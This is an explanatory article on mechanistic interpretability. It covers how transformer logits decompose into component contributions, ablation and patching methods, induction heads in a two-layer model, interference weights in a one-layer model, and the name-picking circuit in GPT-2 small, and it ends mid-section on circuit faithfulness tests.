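# How transformers compute the next token: sequential circuits or many parallel paths

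## What a transformer adds up, and two descriptions of it

A transformer is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or, often, part of one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. To write a long answer, the model predicts one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

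Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the numbers inside a transformer produce a particular output. Its researchers use two descriptions of a prediction. In one, a few components work in sequence, each depending on the output of the one before it. In the other, many components each shift the prediction slightly, and the sum of these shifts determines the result. The description that fits may well differ between prompts, so researchers have had to test it case by case.

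### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

A competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". This is a common example in the field, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) builds its walkthrough on it. The model first splits the text into tokens, and models differ in how they do this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

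From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer of the model adds to it twice, first from an attention layer and then from an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron):

x_next = x + a + m

Here x is the stream at one position as it enters the layer, a is the attention output, and m is the MLP output, which the model computes from x + a. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, saw hints that some components do this. A few model families depart from this order. In the GPT-NeoX line, which includes the Pythia models, both outputs are computed from the same x, so an MLP layer cannot use what attention adds in the same layer. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, left those models out for that reason.

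An attention layer consists of several heads, the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, based on how well the current position's "query" vector matches the "key" vector of the position being weighted. It then adds up the positions' "value" vectors, scaled by those weights, and writes the result into the current position's stream. The last token of the prompt is "in", and its own vector holds nothing about any landmark, so information about the Colosseum has to reach that position through a head, or through several heads in turn. Heads in the same layer don't use each other's output. The usual formula stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector separately.

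An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each neuron measures how far the stream points in one direction, passes that number through a non-linear function, and adds a second fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, and its stream is 768 numbers wide.

The model normalises the stream after the last layer, as it does before every attention and MLP layer, by dividing it by a measure of its size (some versions first subtract the average). A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

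Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit is a sum too. Write u for the direction in the stream that raises "Rome", with the final normalisation folded into it:

logit(Rome) = (embedding · u) + (each head's output · u) + (each MLP layer's output · u)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full derivation. For GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The sum is exact, but the divisor inside u depends on all the terms together.

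Every prediction is an exact sum of many parts, but this doesn't establish the second picture, because the sum doesn't show how each part was produced. Suppose one head only helps a later head find the Colosseum, and only the later head writes toward "Rome". The sum is still exact and the first head's term is about zero, yet the model wouldn't reach the answer without that head.

### Measuring what a component does

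A component is any part that writes to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron or channel within one. Researchers have three main ways to find out what a component contributes.

Direct logit attribution measures how much each term in the sum directly adds to a token's logit. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", takes each component's output at the last position, and calculates how much that output adds to the logit for "Rome". The method needs only one run, but it gives no credit to a component that affects the logit only through other components.

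Ablation replaces a component's output and runs the model again to see how much of the lead for "Rome" is gone. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or a resampled value, meaning its output on some other input such as "The Louvre is in". The architecture doesn't make any of these the neutral choice. The choice made little difference when Oskin removed the largest contributors from a model built like GPT-2 small; the share of predictions that changed varied by at most seven percentage points across the three replacements. It matters far more when the researcher keeps a handful of components and replaces everything else.

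Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". This shows which activations are enough to restore "Paris". Patching from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run instead shows which activations the model needs to produce "Paris", and is the same operation as resampled ablation.

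The choice of prompts determines what patching can find, because a positive result always reflects a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as a source prompt to locate where the model tracks the language. Both prompts name the same landmark, so patching components that process only the landmark should have little effect.

The size of the swap also matters. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer 20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum. The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". But this swap transfers the entire running sum at that position, including everything the earlier layers wrote there, so the effect could come from one head or from fifty. To find out which components are responsible, researchers patch single components or use path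 patching, which lets the swapped activation affect only one chosen later component.

Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by less and all the logits grow together. A raw drop in the logit for "Rome" therefore mixes this growth with the damage being measured. Oskin instead uses the margin, the target's logit minus its strongest rival's, because a shift common to all logits cancels out.

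### Two descriptions, and why they overlap

A path is one route from an input token to the output logits through a chosen series of components. The shortest path uses no components at all: the token's own vector goes directly into the unembedding. Longer paths rely on composition, in which a later component uses what an earlier one wrote. One path for the Colosseum prompt might start at the landmark's tokens, go through an early MLP layer that adds something about Rome, and continue through a head that carries this to the last position. On another, a head might respond to "is in" and raise every city a little. (Both are invented, to show what a path is.)

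A circuit is a small set of components and the connections between them that is supposed to carry out a given behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a graph of nodes and weighted connections, and defines a circuit as the sub-graph responsible for the behaviour. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a certain kind of sentence using 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues) calls finding circuits that people can understand "a central goal" of the field.

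According to the circuit description, a small set of components is enough to produce the behaviour, and the later components in the set need the earlier ones. This is false if the model loses the behaviour when only those components are active, if removing them doesn't change the behaviour, or if the later ones work just as well when a researcher cuts them off from the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tested their own circuit against similar standards. The two most relevant here are faithfulness (whether the circuit alone reproduces what the model does) and completeness (whether it includes everything that contributes). They reported that the results supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps in it.

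According to the ensemble description, a prediction is mainly the sum of many partly independent paths, few of them indispensable. A single removal that eliminates the answer is evidence against this description, and so is a finding that most of the total comes through one long chain. The word "ensemble" entered this discussion through *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks. Ferrando and colleagues apply the word to transformers in general, and Elhage and colleagues apply it to very small ones, whose paths they could write out one by one.

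A small model illustrates the ensemble description. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a recent note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, studies a transformer trained with a single layer and no normalisation, so its logits are a plain sum over three routes. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three routes ranks "E" first. The direct route from the current token scores " Mrs" highest, the attention route scores "ely" highest, and the MLP route scores "ATION" highest, which would give the non-word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly high on all three. But the MLP also takes attention's output as input, so even here the routes are only partly independent.

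The two descriptions overlap, because a circuit is itself one or more long paths. Nobody in this debate disputes that components compose or that logits add. The disagreement is about which paths contribute most to the output and how much they depend on one another. A circuit of 26 heads can contain several that do much the same thing in parallel, and a sum of many paths can include one that matters a great deal.

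Paths also differ from an ordinary ensemble because they share parts. An ordinary ensemble averages the outputs of separately built models, so removing one model leaves the others unchanged. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, and a path can go through or skip each one, which gives 2^24 paths, about 17 million, even without counting attention heads separately. Deleting one layer removes half of them. It can also change the surviving paths, because an MLP neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, and that response generally differs from the sum of its responses to each input alone. In a model with MLP layers, therefore, running every path alone and adding the results does not give the model's output. The outputs that add up exactly are those the components produce when they run together. Veit and colleagues similarly concede that image networks are "not strict ensembles", even though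 they behave like ensembles.

### Order, additivity, redundancy

Three tests make the disagreement measurable. The first is a test of order, which checks whether a later component needs an earlier one. The researcher ablates the earlier component, or only the connection between the two, and sees whether the later one still writes toward the answer. It should stop or go wrong if the circuit description is right, and carry on largely as before if the ensemble description is right.

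Two components are additive if the effect of removing both equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Additivity has to be tested by removing components, because direct attributions add up in every transformer by construction. Removal effects can differ widely from direct attributions. When Oskin removed top contributors, the target logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of their total attribution, because the remaining components then computed something different.

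Removing components from a transformer tests how redundant they are. If the circuit description is right, removing a key component should break the behaviour. Under the ensemble description, removing a single component should usually have little effect, and performance should decline gradually as more are removed.

To see how the tests distinguish different arrangements, suppose the logit for "Rome" is 6 higher than the logit for "Paris", and a researcher removes component A, component B, or both.

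| Arrangement | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: B writes all 6 logits, but only if A feeds it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Independent sum: A and B write 2 each, other parts write 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Backup: A writes all 6, and B takes over if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a chain, the effects of removing components one at a time add up to more than the effect of removing them together, and with a backup they add up to less. Only the independent sum passes the additivity test. The backup passes the redundancy test but fails additivity badly, so surviving a removal is weak evidence for an ensemble unless researchers also remove components in groups.

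Heimersheim and Nanda treat the chain as an AND gate and the backup as an OR gate, and warn that testing one part at a time can miss components. Ablating single parts reveals every part of an AND gate but neither part of an OR gate, because the other part still produces the output. Restoring single parts in a corrupted run does the opposite, revealing the parts of an OR gate but missing those of an AND gate. A researcher who only ablates single components will therefore tend to find chains and miss backups.

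The result of an ablation experiment can depend on how confident the original prediction was and on how large the removed pieces are. Losing 2 logits changes the top token if its lead was 1 logit but not if it was 6, so the margin is more informative than whether the top token changed. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small may be indispensable as a whole even if no single one of its 3,072 neurons is. The layer would then look like a link in a chain to a researcher who removes all of it, and like an ensemble to one who removes single neurons.

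## Two small transformers whose paths can be written out

Nobody can list every path through GPT-2 small, and its MLP layers would prevent anyone from adding the paths up. Researchers have written out the paths for two smaller models. Elhage and colleagues built a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, whose paths they could multiply out. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson, describes a one-layer model with an MLP. Both models get much of their output from short paths that add up, but they also contain steps that depend on earlier steps, a dependence that a list of paths doesn't show.

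### Multiplying out two attention layers

The model Elhage and colleagues studied has 12 heads in each layer. They left out biases and treated normalisation as a rescaling, most of which they could fold into the neighbouring weights.

An attention head does two separate jobs. It selects which positions to read using its attention pattern, a table of weights over positions. It uses its OV matrix (the value matrix followed by the head's output matrix) to turn the vector at the source position into the vector it writes. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who built a tool for inspecting the heads of large models, cite this as one reason heads are harder to visualise than neurons.

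For a given pattern, the head's output is linear in the stream, so its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each. The pattern itself is not linear, because the scores for how well queries match keys go through a softmax, the same exponentiate-and-divide step that turns logits into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine two runs, the first of which records every head's pattern. The second uses those recorded patterns even if the stream changes, so its logits are a linear function of the tokens.

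Write H1 for the 12 heads of layer 1 added together, H2 for those of layer 2, and 1 for leaving the stream as it is. Layer 1 turns the embedding x0 into x0 + H1x0, or (1 + H1)x0. Layer 2 does the same to the result:

x2 = (1 + H2)(1 + H1)x0 = x0 + H1x0 + H2x0 + H2H1x0

The unembedding then turns each term into a contribution to the logits. Since H1 and H2 are each a sum of 12 heads, the four terms split further:

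| Term | Route | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| x0 | No heads | 1 |
| H1x0 | One layer 1 head | 12 |
| H2x0 | One layer 2 head | 12 |
| H2H1x0 | A layer 1 head, then a layer 2 head | 144 |
| All | | 169 |

The total is 13 × 13, because a path has 13 options at each layer: one of the 12 heads, or none.

The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only adjust for which tokens tend to follow it. It often handles pairs that no grammatical rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

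A path through one head links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. If "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely. The same head can make "bay" more likely after "keep" and "at". But its attention pattern depends only on the earlier and current tokens, and its output only on the earlier and next ones, so a head that does both also makes "bay" more likely after "keep" and "in", giving "keep in bay". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind when they read the weights of a one-layer model.

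A path through two heads moves information twice, so if both heads attend to the previous token, the path carries information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, each the product of the two heads' corresponding matrices.

They measured how much each length of path matters by running the model repeatedly on the same text with the recorded patterns. In one run they computed what every head would write but added zeros to the stream instead, so that only the direct path reached the logits. In the next run they added the outputs saved from the run before. Those outputs depended on the embeddings alone, so this brought in the 24 one-head paths and nothing longer. A final run added the outputs saved from that one, which brought in the 144 two-head paths and restored the full model. The fall in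 loss between one run and the next is the contribution of that length of path. (The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.)

The 144 two-head paths together had what Elhage and colleagues call a "pretty small marginal effect". Most of the effect came from the 25 shorter paths, and among the single heads, those in layer 2 mattered most. This result may not carry over to larger models, because the number of head pairs grows faster than the number of heads. A model the shape of GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

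Judged by this measurement alone, the two-layer model is an ensemble of short paths. Yet its most powerful behaviour takes two heads in sequence.

### An induction head, step by step

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", the head raises the logit for "B". Elhage and colleagues show this on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where names like "Dursley" span more than one token. Suppose for simplicity that "Dursley" splits into "Durs" and "ley", and that the model has just reached "Durs" for the second time.

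1. At the first "ley", a layer 1 head attends to the position just before it and copies information about "Durs" into the stream. The stream at "ley" now represents that position's own token and also the one before it.
2. At the second "Durs", a layer 2 head computes a query from the current token.
3. The layer 2 head's key matrix reads what the layer 1 head wrote. The key at "ley" therefore stands for "Durs", matches the query, and gets a high score.
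4. The layer 2 head attends to "ley". Its OV matrix copies the token it finds there, so the logit for "ley" goes up.

The layer 1 head, a previous-token head, determines where the layer 2 head attends, but adds nothing useful directly to the logit for "ley". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition it changes the values, which are the information the later head moves. The 144 two-head paths in the expansion all use V-composition.

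The attention scores can be multiplied out too. Each layer 2 head computes its queries and keys from the stream after layer 1, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 12 heads, so each score is a sum of 13 × 13 terms. The induction head relies mainly on the term whose query comes straight from the embedding and whose key comes through the previous-token head. These terms add to a score that then goes through the softmax, not to a logit.

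Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two ways. They first ran the model on random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which word follows which don't help there, but the heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights. If a head copies, the matrix that links the token it attends to with the logits should have mostly positive eigenvalues, meaning that groups of tokens raise their own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The matrix that matches the current token with the token before the source position should also have mostly positive eigenvalues, for the same reason. Every induction head in the model scored very high for positive eigenvalues on both matrices. They had picked these heads for their large K-composition, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so this second result supports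 the account. It doesn't prove it, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

The paper at first reported that K-composition with a single previous-token head was the only significant composition in the model. A later correction attributed this claim partly to a bug in the code for one diagram. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore has more sequential structure than the paper first reported, though the previous-token head is still as important as before.

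### What fixing the attention patterns hides

In the path expansion, an induction head appears as a path through one head. The token "ley" goes in, the layer 2 head copies it, and the logit for "ley" rises. The previous-token head isn't on this path because it acts through the layer 2 head's attention pattern, which the expansion takes as given.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can hide. Suppose the induction head can attend to 100 positions, and that copying a token with its full attention would raise that token's logit by 5. With the previous-token head working, "ley" scores 8 higher than every other position. Its share of the attention is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99), or about 0.97, and the head adds 4.84 to the logit. If a researcher removes the previous-token head and lets the model recompute its attention, all 100 positions score the same, "ley" gets 0.01 of the attention,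 and the head adds 0.05. (The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a marker at the start of the text when they find no match, which also leaves them adding almost nothing.)

| Removed | Logit lost, attention recomputed | Logit lost, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 4.79 | 0 |
| Induction head | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Both | 4.84 | 4.84 |

When the model recomputes its attention, the effects of removing each head alone sum to 9.63, while removing both together has an effect of 4.84, which is the pattern a chain produces. When attention is fixed, the separate effects add up to exactly the joint effect. The previous-token head then looks irrelevant, and a researcher would conclude that the model passes the additivity test. The two columns use the same heads and prompt, and differ only in whether the earlier head can still affect where the later one attends.

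The measurement of path lengths has the same limit, because it used recorded attention patterns throughout. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the small contribution from two-head paths rules out an important role for V-composition in this model but does not measure Q- or K-composition. Their procedure could be adapted to isolate either one.

Gradient-based methods can miss the previous-token head for a related reason. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes very slightly. Once a head gives 97 percent of its attention to one position, as in the example, a slight change in the score changes that share by only about 3 percent as much. These methods therefore assign little credit to the token that made the head attend there, even though the head would attend somewhere else without it.

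### Why an MLP layer breaks the sum

The expansion works only if each step is linear, and MLP neurons are nonlinear. For example, a neuron might compute f(z) = max(0, z − 1), which is zero until the input z passes 1 and then equals the excess. It receives input a from the embedding and input b from an attention head.

| a | b | f(a) + f(b) | f(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

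In the first row, neither input alone activates the neuron, but the two together do. In the second row, the head switches off a neuron that the embedding would have activated. Adding the separate responses therefore underestimates the neuron's output in the first row and overestimates it in the second.

One could record whether this neuron was on and hold it in that state, as with the attention patterns. The first row then becomes an exact sum again, 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. But without the attention head, the sum now gives an output of −0.2, when the neuron would really output 0. The neuron's state depended on both inputs, and holding it fixed hides that dependence. Many transformers instead use GeLU, a smoother function with no clean on and off state. Elhage and colleagues name it as the reason they couldn't multiply through MLP layers as they had through attention.

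It is easy to write down an expansion that looks right and isn't. For a single layer, with Att for its attention layer and M for its MLP layer, the tempting version is

x + Att(x) + M(x) + M(Att(x))

but what the model computes is

x + Att(x) + M(x + Att(x))

Two descriptions remain true despite this. One is the summed view, which adds the embedding to whatever each component wrote during the actual run. This sum is exact, and direct logit attribution uses it. For one layer, it consists of the three terms in the second formula.

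The unrolled view lists every route separately. The single layer has four: straight through, through attention, from the embedding into the MLP, and from attention into the MLP. The MLP produces one output from the last two together, so neither has a separate output to add to the others. A researcher can still test one of these routes by changing what the MLP receives from attention without changing what attention adds directly to the logits, which is a case of path patching. The result shows whether the route matters, but the effects of several such interventions needn't add up to the effect of making them all at once.

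### One layer with an MLP

The model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream 256 numbers wide, four heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on openly licensed English text and code. Because the model has only one layer, its heads can't compose with one another, and the only sequential step is from attention into the MLP.

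This model completes ACETYLCHOLINE correctly, although its direct, attention and MLP routes each favour a different wrong token. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the correct token, "E", gets 3 from every route, it totals 9. A wrong token that gets 5 from one route and −1 from each of the other two totals only 3.

It isn't obvious whether the incorrect top predictions serve some purpose in other contexts. The last token the model reads is "IN", and the direct route combines a contribution from that token with one from its position in the text. In the token's contribution alone, the strongest link from "IN" is to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, any effect this link has is harmful.

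Such links exist because the stream is narrow. A full table of links from each of 4,096 tokens to each of 4,096 logits has about 16.8 million entries. The model produces them all from two matrices, the embedding and the unembedding, which together contain about 2.1 million numbers. It can't set each entry independently, so training that makes some entries useful pushes others to unwanted values. The note calls a link an interference weight if it connects two interpretable parts of the model through the stream and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

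To find these weights, Turner, Wu and Batson first rewrote the model so that every link had its own number. They trained a transcoder, a wider replacement for the MLP, because MLP neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder approximates the MLP's output using 4,096 features, each a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property. They added the transcoder's error back in so that the rewritten model gives the same output as the original. Multiplying out the matrices then gave 331 million links in six families. The counts below follow from the model's dimensions, and "tokens" includes the model's 1,024 positions.

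| Link | Number (millions) | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | 21.0 | Logits |
| Tokens through attention to logits | 83.9 | Logits |
| Features to logits | 16.8 | Logits |
| Tokens to features | 21.0 | Which features are active |
| Tokens through attention to features | 83.9 | Which features are active |
| Tokens to attention scores | 104.9 | Where heads attend |

Only the first three families add to the logits. The other three, which contain about 63 percent of the links, affect the output by changing a later step, so even in a one-layer model, direct logit attribution can't measure their contribution.

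Looking at only one route into a feature can be misleading. One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in repeated declarations in program code. Its largest positive direct links come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through attention with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs sum to a nearly constant value. The direct links alone would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. It depends instead on attention to tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate that the text is code. Other whitespace tokens attend to the same things as newlines, so attention alone can't distinguish them. But those tokens have strong negative direct links to the feature, so it needs more attention input to become active on them than on a newline. The feature therefore needs the right context through attention and the right current token through the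 direct route, as in the first row of the neuron example.

### Effectiveness, helpfulness and pruning

Turner, Wu and Batson score each link in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the link changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a link of weight w into logit j, it is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is how active the source is and p is the probability the model gives to token j. This approximates the divergence, in nats, between the model's output with the link and without it. The factor p(1 − p) explains how a strong link can have almost no effect. A link that adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045 at that position. One that adds only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08.

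A link's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a researcher removes it, so a harmful link has negative helpfulness. Removing the link that adds 1 to the logit of a token at probability 0.2 raises the loss by about 0.86 nats when that token comes next and lowers it by about 0.14 when another token does. The link therefore lowers the average loss only if its token comes next more than about 13.5 percent of the time in such contexts. Most links similarly help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a very large amount of text to tell whether one helps overall.

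The link from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the best links from the same token. Competing routes keep "utions" so improbable that the link hardly changes the output. Ranking the links from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the rest of the top few are also plausible upper-case continuations.

Link size is sometimes a good guide. A feature for Chinese text has its largest links to the tokens that build Chinese characters, and those links help. Ranking by effectiveness can also fail. For a feature active on the endings of French words, it still places some of the most harmful links among the helpful ones. Across the whole model, though, the most effective links are overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful link is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

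Turner, Wu and Batson then pruned the model, removing the least effective links first and measuring the loss on text they had kept out of training.

| Links removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing all 4,096 tokens with equal probability, so its links together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats. Removing 70 percent of the links loses about 0.2 percent of that reduction, and removing 85 percent loses about 1.4 percent, but that still leaves around 50 million of the 331 million links. Performance is much worse with only 1 percent left, which is about as many numbers as the original model has parameters.

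A better ranking would probably not get much further. In a random sample of 7,765 links, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness, and 12.7 percent were dead. Tens of percent of all links remain even if we count only those whose benefit is statistically clear. But the benefit is very uneven. By the note's estimate, 2.43 percent of the links hold 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent hold 99 percent. So whether this model has a few important links or tens of millions depends heavily on how much of its performance an explanation has to cover.

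The number of links also depends on the basis, the set of coordinates used to describe the computation. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the same model would look sparser in another basis. Listing links token by token may split one simple rule into thousands of entries. If the model had a rule that word-ending tokens make word-beginning tokens more likely, a basis built on parts of speech or positions within words could express it in a few links. The three have not found such a basis. Until someone does, the count of 50 million links reflects both the model and the chosen coordinates, so it is weak evidence that the computation has that many independent parts.

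### Order, additivity and redundancy in both models

Order clearly matters for induction heads in the two-layer model. An induction head needs information from a layer 1 head about where the repeated token was, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as "totally reliant" on that head. Their evidence comes from the weights and the attention patterns, which agree with each other and with the behaviour on random text. Outside the induction heads, the case for order is weaker because what layer 2 heads write depends little on what layer 1 heads wrote. In the one-layer model, the newline feature needs input from attention before it can write anything. But the links that feed features generally have less effect than those that go straight to the logits, so order matters less there, at least when links are considered one at a time.

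Additivity holds exactly in the two-layer model as long as the attention patterns stay fixed. Once the model can recompute them, an induction head and its previous-token head should behave like a chain. The published figures allow a rough check of additivity in the one-layer model. If the average helpfulness of the sampled links held for all 331 million, the single removals would add up to about 5.7 nats. The links are worth 4.94 nats together, which is closer to that sum than one might expect given the model's MLP and softmax. The check is rough because a couple of hundred links dominate the sample's total, and because chains and backups push such a total in opposite directions and can cancel out. Removing many links at once may also have effects that the single removals don't predict, according to the note.

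The one-layer model still works after losing 70 percent of its links because those links barely affected its output. The pruning result is therefore little evidence about whether other links can compensate when an important one is removed. Testing for that kind of redundancy would require removing the most effective links, first one at a time and then in groups. The two-layer model has several induction heads that do much the same job, so removing one might have little effect. But they share the previous-token head, so removing that head would impair them all.

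## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small back from the output, one connection at a time, because nobody can write out the model's paths as Elhage and colleagues did for their two-layer model. The 26 heads they found work in a clear sequence, but most steps involve several heads working at once.

### The task

A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A simple rule for getting the answer is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 English first names, with either the repeated name or the other name coming first.

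Over 100,000 prompts, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated one, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the prompts. Its average probability was only 49 percent, since such a sentence can also continue with a word like "the". The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but it explains little about how the model predicts that a name should come next.

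### What each class of head reads and writes

The table uses the prompt above. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "and" | Where the first "John" is |
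| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Mostly names | Little, while the name movers work |

The model first has to detect that "John" is a repeat. Duplicate-token heads do this by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads detect the repeat indirectly, by attending from the second "John" to "and", which a previous-token head has marked as the token after "John". They would normally predict "and", but in this circuit, later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John".

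This information is now stored at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at "to". The S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject) move the information to "to". They give the second "John" an average of 51 percent of their attention and copy what the earlier heads wrote there.

The name movers then compute their queries from the stream at "to". The S-Inhibition signal steers them away from "John", so "Mary" gets 59 percent of their attention on average. They copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each name mover's OV matrix and looked at which logits rose. The input name was among the top five logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

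This sequence uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the values that S-Inhibition heads move, and S-Inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

The S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by taking these heads' outputs from altered sentences and patching them into the original run. Swapping the two names in the first clause, for example, leaves the repeated name the same but reverses its position. Using random names in the same places keeps the position signal and makes the name signal useless. The resulting logit differences were:

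| | Original name signal | Random name signal | Reversed name signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position signal | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Reversed position signal | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model predicts "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John". The position signal matters more than the name signal. It seems to encode relative position, because patching in outputs from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two "Johns", left the result unchanged.

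The negative name movers lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues guess that they hedge the model's predictions, limiting the loss when it is confidently wrong.

### Path patching

Ablating head 8.6 changes everything downstream of it, so the result can't show whether the head acts on the name movers or directly on the logits. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. To test the route from 8.6 to the name movers' queries, a researcher does the following:

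1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, in which nobody is mentioned twice. Save every head's output from both runs.
2. Start another run on the original sentence. Give 8.6 its output from the altered sentence and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute. Since no other head can react, the change reaches the name movers only through the stream and the MLP layers.
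4. Save the queries the name movers would compute from this altered stream.
5. Run the original sentence again with only those queries replaced, let everything after them react, and measure the logit difference.

A large drop means the route matters. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The search began by patching routes into the logits, which showed that only a few late heads, including the name movers, had a large effect. Patching routes into the name movers' queries led to the four S-Inhibition heads. Patching routes into those heads' values led to duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching routes into the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads.

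Both sentences in a pair have the same grammar, so the method can't find heads that only track grammar. The method also treats any MLP layer along a route as part of the connection, so the circuit contains no MLP layers, even though the model can't do the task without them. Removing the first MLP layer alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the other eleven has little effect, but removing all eleven lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

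### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They averaged within each sentence template to preserve information about grammar.

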